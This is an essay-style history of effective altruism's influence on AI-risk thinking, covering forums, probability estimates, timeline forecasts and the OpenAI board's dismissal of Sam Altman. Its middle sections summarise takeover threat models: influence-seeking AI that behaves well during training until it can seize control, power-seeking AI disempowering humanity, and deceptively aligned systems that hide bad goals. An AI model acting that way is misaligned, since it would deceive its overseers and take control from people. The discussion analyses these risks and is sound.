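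Neither survey can show how many careers the podcast changed. Both reached people who were already interested, so they missed those who listened to many episodes without changing their plans. The 45% also covers only the respondents who named 80,000 Hours. If 30% of all respondents had named it, about 14% of the whole group would have credited the podcast, and some of them would probably have found the field anyway through a friend or a book. The charity can trace its job board's effects more directly. It knows of 142 people who took up opportunities in 2024 that they had found there, though some might have found them elsewhere.

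80,000 Hours sometimes acts on disappointing results. It spent $4.8 million on online advertising and sponsorship over two and a half years, concluded that the advertisements were attracting too few promising people for the money, and cut its marketing budget by about two-thirds.

In 2025 the podcast's staff said they expected about 80% of episodes to concern AI. One listener replied that he had recommended the show to dozens of people before the change but to nobody since. Another asked for guests who doubt that today's methods will lead to human-level AI. A member of the team answered that he had also begun to worry the show was too narrow and repetitive, but that current circumstances required a different strategy.

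### Other newsletters, blogs and podcasts

| Outlet | Main audience | Money | Tie to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours Podcast (2017) | People choosing a career | 80,000 Hours' donors, above all Open Philanthropy | Belongs to an EA organisation |
| Alignment Newsletter (2018) | Alignment researchers | Rohin Shah wrote it alongside his research jobs | Shah's first employer, CHAI, had Open Philanthropy funding |
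| AXRP (2020) | Alignment researchers | Long-Term Future Fund, listeners | EA money |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | People interested in the risks of technology | The institute's donors | Some shared donors |
| Slate Star Codex (2013), then Astral Codex Ten (2021) | General readers, many of them rationalists | Reader subscriptions since 2021 | Alexander supports the movement |
| Don't Worry About the Vase | People who follow AI closely | Includes reader subscriptions | Shared readers |
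| Future Perfect (2018) | Readers of the news site Vox | Rockefeller Foundation at first, later other grants | Some EA-linked money |

Rohin Shah began the Alignment Newsletter as a doctoral student at CHAI and continued it after moving to DeepMind. He summarised new papers and forum posts and added his own opinion of each. A researcher with an hour a week could use it to follow the whole field, though largely through Shah's judgement. Daniel Filan goes into more detail on his podcast AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, where he usually questions one researcher about one piece of work and publishes a transcript. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, has supported the show.

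The Future of Life Institute's podcast covers a broader range of subjects, including nuclear weapons. Vox's Future Perfect had the most general audience, and its writers covered global poverty and farm animals as well as AI. Dylan Matthews, who had complained in 2015 that AI was crowding out concern for the poor, helped start it. Its first funder, the Rockefeller Foundation, has no particular connection with effective altruism. In 2022 Future Perfect also won a grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation for a reporting project. Vox paused the project after his company collapsed.

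Alexander and Mowshowitz work for themselves. Alexander, a psychiatrist, also writes about medicine, politics and statistics, so many readers came to his blogs for other subjects and found the arguments about AI there. Mowshowitz publishes long weekly summaries of AI news. 80,000 Hours calls him "a superhuman information-absorbing-and-processing machine" in episode notes reproduced in Rephonic's *80,000 Hours Podcast with Rob Wiblin*. Because he has often criticised effective altruism, he is the clearest case of a writer connected to it mainly through shared readers, though he also helped to organise the alignment prize.

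### Can a forum replace peer review?

The Alignment Forum's founders said that twenty years earlier they might have invested in a journal or a conference, but they chose a website because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They were right about speed, since Manheim and Garrabrant had corrected and extended a blog post in ten weeks, less time than many journals take to review a submission.

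Open criticism is another benefit. Karnofsky published his criticism of the Singularity Institute on a forum associated with the institute, and its staff replied there. In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid people to argue against its views on AI. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to three economists who argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. A second-place prize went to an essay claiming that an AI has less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptively aligned by default, meaning that it behaves well only to hide bad goals. Few funders pay for criticism of their own views, though doing so does not prove that they will accept it.

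Supporters also value forecasts that others can check. The EA Forum lets authors embed predictions from sites such as Metaculus and run polls that record when readers change their minds. Forecasts can still be hard to score. In 2018, 34 people invited to test the Alignment Forum predicted that together they would write about one post a day. Nearly three years later the forum had about 2,000 posts, or roughly two a day, but several hundred people had written them, so the total doesn't show whether the 34 were right.

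Forum voting requires less scrutiny than a journal's peer review. A journal editor picks reviewers for their expertise and expects them to read the whole paper, and the author normally has to respond to their comments before publication. Forum readers can vote after reading two paragraphs, and nobody has to check a proof. On LessWrong, authors with over 2,000 karma can delete comments on their own front-page posts.

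Publishing papers has not solved this problem either. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Nine discussed their limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with a sample this small the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. He did not study forum posts, so his result does not show that forums are worse, but it suggests that turning a post into a paper may not get anyone to test it.

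The forums' jargon lets insiders write "regressional Goodhart" in place of a paragraph, but it also keeps other people out. When readers of the prize announcement discussed why papers seem more respectable than blog posts, they said posts lack "the shining light of Ra", a local joke about prestige that few outsiders could follow. LessWrong warns newcomers that they may lose karma if they lack background knowledge that regular users expect. One newcomer who followed the Alignment Forum's reading list in late 2021 started with the illustrated version of "Embedded Agency" and found it a confusing introduction.

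Critics of the voting system worry most about status. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that the most active users are probably the most committed effective altruists, so their extra votes amplify any groupthink. A commenter on *Please don't vote brigade* complained that the system confuses popularity on the forum with expertise. Defenders reply that people who have written things others value usually recognise good writing, and that their downvotes make moderation manageable. Under *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one user was shocked that insiders could have 16 times an outsider's power. The ratio was smaller in practice because, as another user had pointed out, nobody on the EA Forum had 25,000 karma, so the strongest vote was worth nine points, against one for a newcomer.

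When Garrabrant was choosing which of his posts to enter for the second alignment prize, he listed four and noticed that the more karma a post had, the less important he thought it was. This is almost no evidence that karma rewards the wrong things, because he had deliberately picked posts that no other post of his beat on both karma and importance. Any list chosen that way will rank in opposite orders on the two measures.

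Karma has a simpler flaw in that it partly reflects how many people see a comment. A comment that 1,000 people see can get 30 upvotes, while a better one posted late gets 10 from 100 people. A LessWrong user proposed ranking comments by (upvotes + a) ÷ (views + b), where a ÷ b is the site's average number of upvotes per view. With a = 1 and b = 50, the first comment scores 0.030 and the second 0.073, so the later comment ranks higher. Since 2019 LessWrong has also held an annual review in which users reconsider posts that are at least a year old. This gives overlooked posts a second chance, although the judges come from the same community.

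## 2019 to 2022: the written case for AI risk, and its critics

In 2018, a newcomer who wanted to read the whole case for worrying about AI had to piece it together from Bostrom's book and dozens of forum posts. Over the next four years, several people in the network wrote the case out at length, usually with numbers. Many of the numbers were guesses, but critics could now reject a particular figure and work out how the conclusion would change.

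### Toby Ord's "one in six"

Toby Ord, a founder of Giving What We Can, published *The Precipice* in March 2020. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. These are the main entries in his table:

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
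| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for about half of the total risk. If the dangers are independent, removing AI from the table lowers the combined risk from about 18% to about 9%.

Ord could estimate natural risks from the roughly 2,000 centuries our species has survived. If nature had a 1 in 100 chance of wiping people out each century, the odds of lasting that long would be about 1 in 500 million. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord worried far more about human-made dangers, which he dated from the first atomic bomb.

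There is no such record for AI. Ord started from what he took to be the view of AI experts, that there was a roughly even chance of machines outperforming people at almost every task within a century. His estimate of one in ten therefore implies a chance of about one in five that such machines, if they arrived, would end humanity's control of its future. He argued that nobody should be shocked if such machines inherited that future, especially since researchers did not know how to align them. This argument makes a substantial risk plausible, but it doesn't show why the chance should be one in five rather than one in fifty.

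Ord knew this, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are not completely objective and are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". He added that someone who put the AI risk at one in 100 was not very far from his own view. Evidence that was eleven times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one would move that person's estimate to one in ten. Ord thought AI should be a global priority at either figure. A rough estimate may be enough for a government deciding whether to take the risk seriously, but a donor choosing between AI and malaria may need a more exact one.

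In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge argued that the field depended on a "techno-utopian approach", a mixture of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism that few people share. They thought it undemocratic for such a small group to decide which futures humanity should fear, and asked for more varied methods and more public deliberation.

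Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe illustrates the objection, because it depends on humanity's potential and he deliberately left open how to measure that. Suppose people lived contentedly on Earth for a billion years but permanently lost the ability to settle other planets. A transhumanist might call that a catastrophe, while most other people might call it a success. The objection has less force against the part of Ord's estimate that concerns extinction, since nearly everyone wants to avoid that. It also doesn't show that his probabilities are too high. A citizens' assembly would face the same lack of evidence about AI, though it might disagree with him about how much to spend.

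Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that she and her co-author had lost friends and collaborators because of the paper, and that some colleagues had worried about how funders would react.

### The argument for strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) made the most careful version of the moral argument. They claimed that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future (more than about a century from now), and does much more good there than in the near future.

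Greaves and MacAskill accepted the objection that the effects of an action often fade, but they looked for exceptions in what they called persistent states, conditions that last an extremely long time once the world enters them. An action that changes which of these states the world ends up in has effects that don't fade. Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state. Rule by an artificial superintelligence could be another, because it could copy itself indefinitely and would never age.

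They then compared the far-future benefits of spending $100 in different ways with the near-term benefits of spending it on bednets, assuming that bednets save a life for about $4,000. Because nobody knows how many people will ever live, they used three estimates. The lowest, 10¹⁴, ignores space settlement and digital minds.

| Lives saved per $100, on average | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
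|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

For AI, they assumed at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Together, these assumptions imply that each billion dollars would cut the risk by at least 0.001 percentage points, or one in a trillion per $100. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, every $100 would save at least 100 lives on average.

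On the lowest estimate of the future, AI is the only one of the three projects that beats bednets, but it also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count the asteroids they have found, whereas Greaves and MacAskill say that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for AI. They support their 0.1% figure with expert opinion, which tended to put the risk at 1–10%, and don't explain how they derived their other figure, 1%. However, the product of the two figures would have to be 4,000 times too high for bednets to do as well.

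AI safety's advantage disappears if only people now alive count. A 0.001% reduction in the risk of killing eight billion people saves 80,000 of them on average, while $1 billion spent on bednets would save 250,000. If the AI risk is 10%, as Ord thought, rather than 0.1%, the same money spent on AI safety saves eight million existing people on average, far more than bednets would. The size of the risk therefore matters to a donor who doubts the value of future people.

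Greaves and MacAskill were less sure how far the argument extends. Their conclusion depends on AI safety being neglected, and they wrote that they did not know whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise noted that the standard arguments support a minimal version of the view, which does not guarantee that huge further investments in the far future would also be worthwhile.

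### Thorstad on inflated expected values

David Thorstad, who worked at the institute that published the paper, thought these calculations greatly exaggerated the value of reducing risk. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, he argued that people who want to spend more on reducing existential risk usually say the risk is high, but if it stays high, humanity will probably die out soon anyway, so getting through this century gains less than it seems.

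Suppose each century that humanity survives has value v, and the chance of extinction in every century is r. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, the gain is f × v, which does not depend on r. Eliminating all of this century's risk is therefore worth only one century of human life, whether the risk was 1% or 50%.

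The table applies this reasoning to Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI, with an assumed ten billion lives per century and their one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk per $100.

| Risk in each later century | Lives at stake if humanity survives this one | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 60 billion | 0.06 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 trillion | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10¹⁴ | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10¹⁸ | 1 million |

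Even their lowest estimate of the future therefore depends on the risk falling to about 1 in 10,000 per century. If it stayed at Ord's one in six, AI safety would still beat bednets, but only by a factor of about two, which is much too small to trust when the inputs are guesses. Someone who expects a risk that high would probably also think the cautious 0.1% for AI is too low, and a higher figure would widen AI safety's lead again.

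*Summary*, an EA Forum digest of a second paper by Thorstad, reports his broader charge that the leading models omit important parameters and so overstate, by many orders of magnitude, the value of reducing risk. One mistake is to treat a small cut in the total risk over all future time as a small achievement. To have even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the average risk per century below about 1 in 700,000, which no single grant could achieve.

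Longtermists can reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that later centuries will be far safer. Philosophers call this idea the time of perils, and Ord's title refers to it. Thorstad argued that the reasons for expecting such safety are too weak unless they rely on AI. A well-aligned superintelligence might protect humanity for a very long time, but then the astronomical value of AI safety depends on a further forecast about what AI will do after it has been made safe. Neither Ord nor anyone else had much evidence for that forecast.

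### "What We Owe the Future" and Torres's objection

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book for general readers, defended ordinary longtermism rather than the strong version. He argued that future people count, that there could be a great many of them, and that people today can affect how those future lives go.

The book's main addition was its attention to values. MacAskill used the abolition of slavery to argue that moral progress isn't inevitable, because a different campaign in another century might have failed. He feared that a government or company with advanced AI could "lock in" its values before humanity had corrected its moral mistakes. This could happen even if the AI did exactly what its owners told it, so solving alignment wouldn't prevent lock-in.

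He proposed judging a change by its significance (how good it is while it lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (how far it depended on somebody acting). In an invented example, a law does 5 units of good a year for 100 years, but it would have been in force for 80 of those years even without the people who campaigned for it. Their contribution is 5 × 100 × 0.2, or 100 units. The method clarifies the questions, but for changes that might last thousands of years it requires estimates that no historian can supply.

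Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once written in support of longtermism, had become its fiercest critic by then. In essays for Current Affairs and Aeon in 2021, Torres argued that the view was dangerous because a believer could excuse almost any harm to people alive today by pointing to trillions of future lives. Torres also objected that it made disasters with survivors, including severe climate change, look unimportant. (Torres later treated longtermism as one part of a larger ideology, under the acronym TESCREAL.)

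Greaves and MacAskill had partly guarded against this. Their argument compares only options that do no net harm in the near future, and they say a person must choose what is best for the far future only when doing so violates no serious moral constraint, such as the ban on killing. MacAskill's book also rejects violating people's rights for the sake of the long term. These limits answer the charge that longtermism, as they state it, permits atrocities. But Torres was writing about what people might do with the idea, and some followers might not respect the limits.

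Torres's complaint about neglecting the present is harder to answer, because no constraint forbids a donor from moving money. In an early draft of their paper, from 2019, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that one could often begin by ignoring an action's effects over the first hundred or even thousand years. They made a similar point more mildly in the later version. By their figures, each billion dollars spent on AI safety could instead have saved 250,000 people from malaria.

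### Christiano's slower disaster

Ord, Greaves and MacAskill took their account of the danger from AI largely from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had described a machine that suddenly outwits everyone. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano thought things would probably go wrong more gradually, with AI in use throughout the economy.

He began with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. A campaign can find out by trial and error which messages make Bob vote for Alice. It can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because it has no quick way to measure success. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so progress on measurable goals outpaces progress on the rest.

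Christiano expected companies to get better at raising profits, eventually by manipulating customers and regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints, eventually by hiding their failures. This is Goodhart's law applied to a whole society. People would notice some of the damage and choose better measures, but the systems would eventually become too complicated to correct. Citizens might get richer for years while losing the ability to steer society, and they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

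Christiano's other worry was AI systems that seek influence and, as Bostrom had warned, have reason to behave well in training. He did not know how often training would produce them. They could be common, since influence helps with many different goals. But engineers modify successful systems a little at a time, and might arrive at one that roughly does the right thing before it is clever enough to pretend to.

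If influence-seeking systems did spread, they would behave well until a war, cyberattack or natural disaster left people unable to recover control. A few automated systems would fail, and the disruption would cause others to fail. Alternatively, generals might give an order and get no response.

*What failure looks like* doesn't assume that one project pulls far ahead, an assumption Hanson had criticized in 2008. Its slow version of failure is much harder to test. Christiano concedes that in the short term it would resemble corporate lobbying and other familiar institutional failures, so a critic could object that it just describes existing capitalism with better software. He argues that with AI, people eventually can't understand the systems well enough to reform them, but the early stages would not show whether that point was coming. The influence-seeking version should at least produce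 warnings, such as an automated company that absconds with money. But Christiano feared that people who dealt efficiently with small failures might never see a medium-sized one before the catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely such a loss of control was. He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that confer power, such as science or hacking, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

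| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of the systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
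| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explained where he might be wrong. Collections of narrow programs might do most jobs, which would remove the incentive in premise 2. He was least sure how to think about premise 3, because testing could expose many bad systems and training might remove the tendency to seek power. Premise 5 requires far more harm than a trillion dollars of damage, which is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expected governments and companies to react to earlier accidents, but doubted they would coordinate well.

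Because the result is a product, doubling any probability doubles it. The next table changes some premises and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 1 rises from 65% to 100% | 7.9% |
| Premise 3 rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Premise 3 falls from 40% to 10% | 1.3% |
| Premises 1 to 5 each rise by ten points | 12% |
| Premises 1 to 5 each fall by ten points | 1.8% |

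Two people who accept every step of the argument can therefore reach 2% and 12% because of differences in their inputs that are too small to defend. When Carlsmith tested high and low inputs, his results ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he admitted his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky had already warned against this kind of calculation, which he called the multiple-stage fallacy. People who divide a claim into many steps tend to give each a moderate probability, which makes the product reassuringly small. They may also forget to update each step's probability on the earlier steps being true. For example, suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and premises 3, 4 and 5 are each 80% likely if it is hard and 10% likely if it is easy. Each premise is 45% likely on its own, and multiplying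 the three gives 9%. But if premise 3 is true, alignment is probably hard, so premise 4 becomes 72% likely. If premise 4 is true as well, premise 5 becomes 79% likely. The chance that all three are true is therefore 26%.

Carlsmith took the warning seriously. He had asked for conditional probabilities, which avoid the error if the person giving them imagines the earlier steps clearly enough. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He acknowledged that this was a weak check because he already knew his six-premise answer. He also pointed out that a short argument can hide steps that are all necessary. Because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, he treated 5% as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two.

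So the objection is a good reason not to treat 5% as a ceiling, but it doesn't supply a better number. In 2012 Karnofsky had complained that the Singularity Institute's supporters ignored how many things had to be true at once. Carlsmith's list makes those things explicit, and most of the uncertainty lies in premises 3 and 5, for which there was little direct evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divided the argument differently, and listed as a separate precondition that some systems will know they are AIs and whether they are in training or in use. Without this knowledge, a system could not easily behave well only during tests.

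Carlsmith named another bias that arithmetic can't remove. The people he talked to most about AI were friends and colleagues who already worried about its risks, and he worked for a funder that had made those risks a priority.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's first premise required a forecast, for which he drew on recent work by his colleagues. The most ambitious was a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, which tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, she said she took the term to mean AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

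Her method compared the computation that such an AI would need with the computation that people could afford:

1. She estimated how much computation a human brain performs, and used this to guess the size of the AI.
2. She estimated the computation needed to train it, using several "anchors" from biology. A low one was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. A very high one was all the computation in animals' brains over the course of evolution. Between them were estimates for training a brain-sized neural network.
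3. She gave each anchor a weight according to how plausible she found it, which produced a range of probabilities for the total.
4. She projected how much computation the largest training run could buy each year. This depends on the price of chips, on how much companies will spend, and on how efficiently their algorithms use the chips.
5. For each year, she worked out the chance that the affordable amount had reached the amount needed.

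The middle estimates depended on how long a system must act before its performance can be judged, because training takes more computation when feedback is slower. A prediction of the next word can be judged immediately, but decisions about running a company may take years to judge.

The median date was around 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra with correctly expecting that AI would keep improving as companies bought more computation. Her mistake was in the fourth step, where she relied mainly on one study of image recognition and assumed that better algorithms would make each unit of computation about 30% more useful every year. The real improvement was about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, she expected effective computation to grow by a factor of 3.6 each year, when it actually grew by a factor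 of 10.7.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times more. At 3.6 times a year that takes nearly 22 years, until about 2042. At 10.7 times a year it takes less than 12 years, until about 2032. (Cotra's own date was later than 2042 partly because companies can't increase their budgets at the early rate forever.)

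Critics at the time mostly focused on other parts of Cotra's model. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. No such method has appeared, although he was right that 2050 looked too late. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model was mainly a restatement of the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. He also noted that Cotra, by her own account, had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the weak point. Marius Hobbhahn, later a founder of Apollo Research, said the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges.

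Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her forecast forward by about a decade.

| Chance of transformative AI | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | – | 15% |
| By 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 50% chance by | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| By 2050 | about 50% | 60% |

Her main reason was that she had lowered her threshold for how capable the AI had to be. In 2020 she had imagined an AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can. By 2022 she thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could then automate the rest of science. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Moving from 15% to 35% is the right response to evidence that is three times as likely if AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

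Cotra openly acknowledged that the opinions around her might also have influenced her. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late. She had heard almost none that they were too early, which is what most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said.

### Karnofsky's "Most Important Century"

Karnofsky relied on Cotra's report in his 2021 blog series, *The Most Important Century*. He still put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%, and added estimates of about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His argument required AI that could do the work of scientists and engineers, but not that one machine seize control. He called such AI PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". If people could copy these systems by the million, centuries of progress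 might happen within a few years.

The result could be good or terrible, depending on who controlled the systems and what goals the systems had. Karnofsky focused most on how permanent the result might be. People could build stable societies of digital minds and settle the galaxy, and whoever was in charge at the start might shape everything that followed.

MacAskill had objected to claims of this kind in 2019. He argued that if civilisation lasts a million centuries, the chance that ours is the most influential is about one in a million before considering any evidence, so we would need very strong evidence to conclude that it is.

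Karnofsky's best answer was that the present is already unusual. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, a multiple larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth at today's pace must therefore be a brief episode. If the decisive changes come during that episode, this century is one of at most a hundred or so candidates, and the starting probability is nearer one in a hundred than one in a million. This answers most of MacAskill's objection. It doesn't settle whether the decisive century is this one or one of the next eighty, and for that Karnofsky had to rely on forecasts such as Cotra's.

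### The same dates in 2026

In 2023 Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, published a version of Cotra's model that let AI speed up its own development, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put newer data on spending and algorithms into Davidson's model and got 2030. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, except among people who expect today's methods to fail.

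In July 2026, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. But the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts that spring, and their median was 2050.

| Forecast | What it dates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | about 2050 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI | about 2060 |
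| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | about 2040 |
| Davidson's model with new data, 2025 | AGI | 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

The experts had to imagine AI that outperforms top-10% professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which partly explains why their date is later. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

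Most of the forecasts that can be compared directly now give dates ten to twenty years earlier than they did, but this doesn't yet make the early ones wrong. Cotra's 2020 forecast gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Capable software alone wouldn't meet her definition, which requires the world economy to double every two and a half years, or grow by about 32% a year, far faster than it grows now.

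## Since 2017: ties to OpenAI, Anthropic and FTX

Some people in the network forecast transformative AI, while others funded, governed or founded the companies that might build it. Open Philanthropy took a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017, and several of Karnofsky's friends left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic and the movement's charities accepted money from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, was secretly using its customers' deposits.

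### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) announced a grant of $30 million, paid over three years. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger arrangement. Open Philanthropy's staff expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

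They wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that aimed to build transformative AI, led the field technically and employed top researchers. They thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. They believed such an organisation could give safety researchers good jobs and make their subject respectable. They also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment and future policy problems.

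Open Philanthropy also disclosed some unusually close relationships. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers, including these two OpenAI employees, when it judged OpenAI to be a leading laboratory. Open Philanthropy's staff also spoke to other laboratories and safety groups, and the judgement turned out to be right. Disclosing the conflict warned readers about it but did not remove it. From August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures with its grants and removed most of the old ones, which made later conflicts harder for outsiders to spot.

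Open Philanthropy said it would later ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leader, and whether the two organisations still agreed about risk. OpenAI plainly stayed a leader, but it is much less clear whether Karnofsky changed its decisions, because board discussions are private. He left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner joined it later that year. She had worked at Open Philanthropy before moving to CSET, a Georgetown policy group that Open Philanthropy funded.

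Open Philanthropy's grant mattered more to OpenAI in 2017 than it would have later. Elon Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, so the grant was among the larger early gifts. In 2023 Microsoft invested $10 billion, over 300 times the amount of the grant.

### Why the directors dismissed Sam Altman

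OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, but the non-profit's board still controlled it and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors did so, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. On 21 November, the board agreed to take Altman back.

The fullest evidence about the directors' reasons comes from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he testifies that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He was waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several left the board in 2023. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives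 against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati gave her own account in 2026, in recorded testimony for Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. She said Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

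The two directors with the clearest ties to effective altruism gave similar reasons for firing Altman. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, testified that the board had worried about lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors. She said on a podcast that Altman had withheld information for years, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project and that the model behind it had already been available for eight months. That explains why Altman might have thought the release unimportant, but it doesn't justify his not telling the board.

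The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not release the full report, so outsiders can't see how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

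In all these accounts, the dispute was about trust. Toner has said the same, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. But trust and safety are hard to separate on a board whose job includes overseeing safety. Some of the information that Toner calls inaccurate was about OpenAI's safety processes, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Musk's lawyers also claimed that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. Sutskever made a related allegation in his memo, but said under questioning that he didn't know whether the review had taken place. A director could therefore have concluded that she couldn't supervise future products, even if she didn't object to any particular one.

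### Did effective altruism drive the dismissal?

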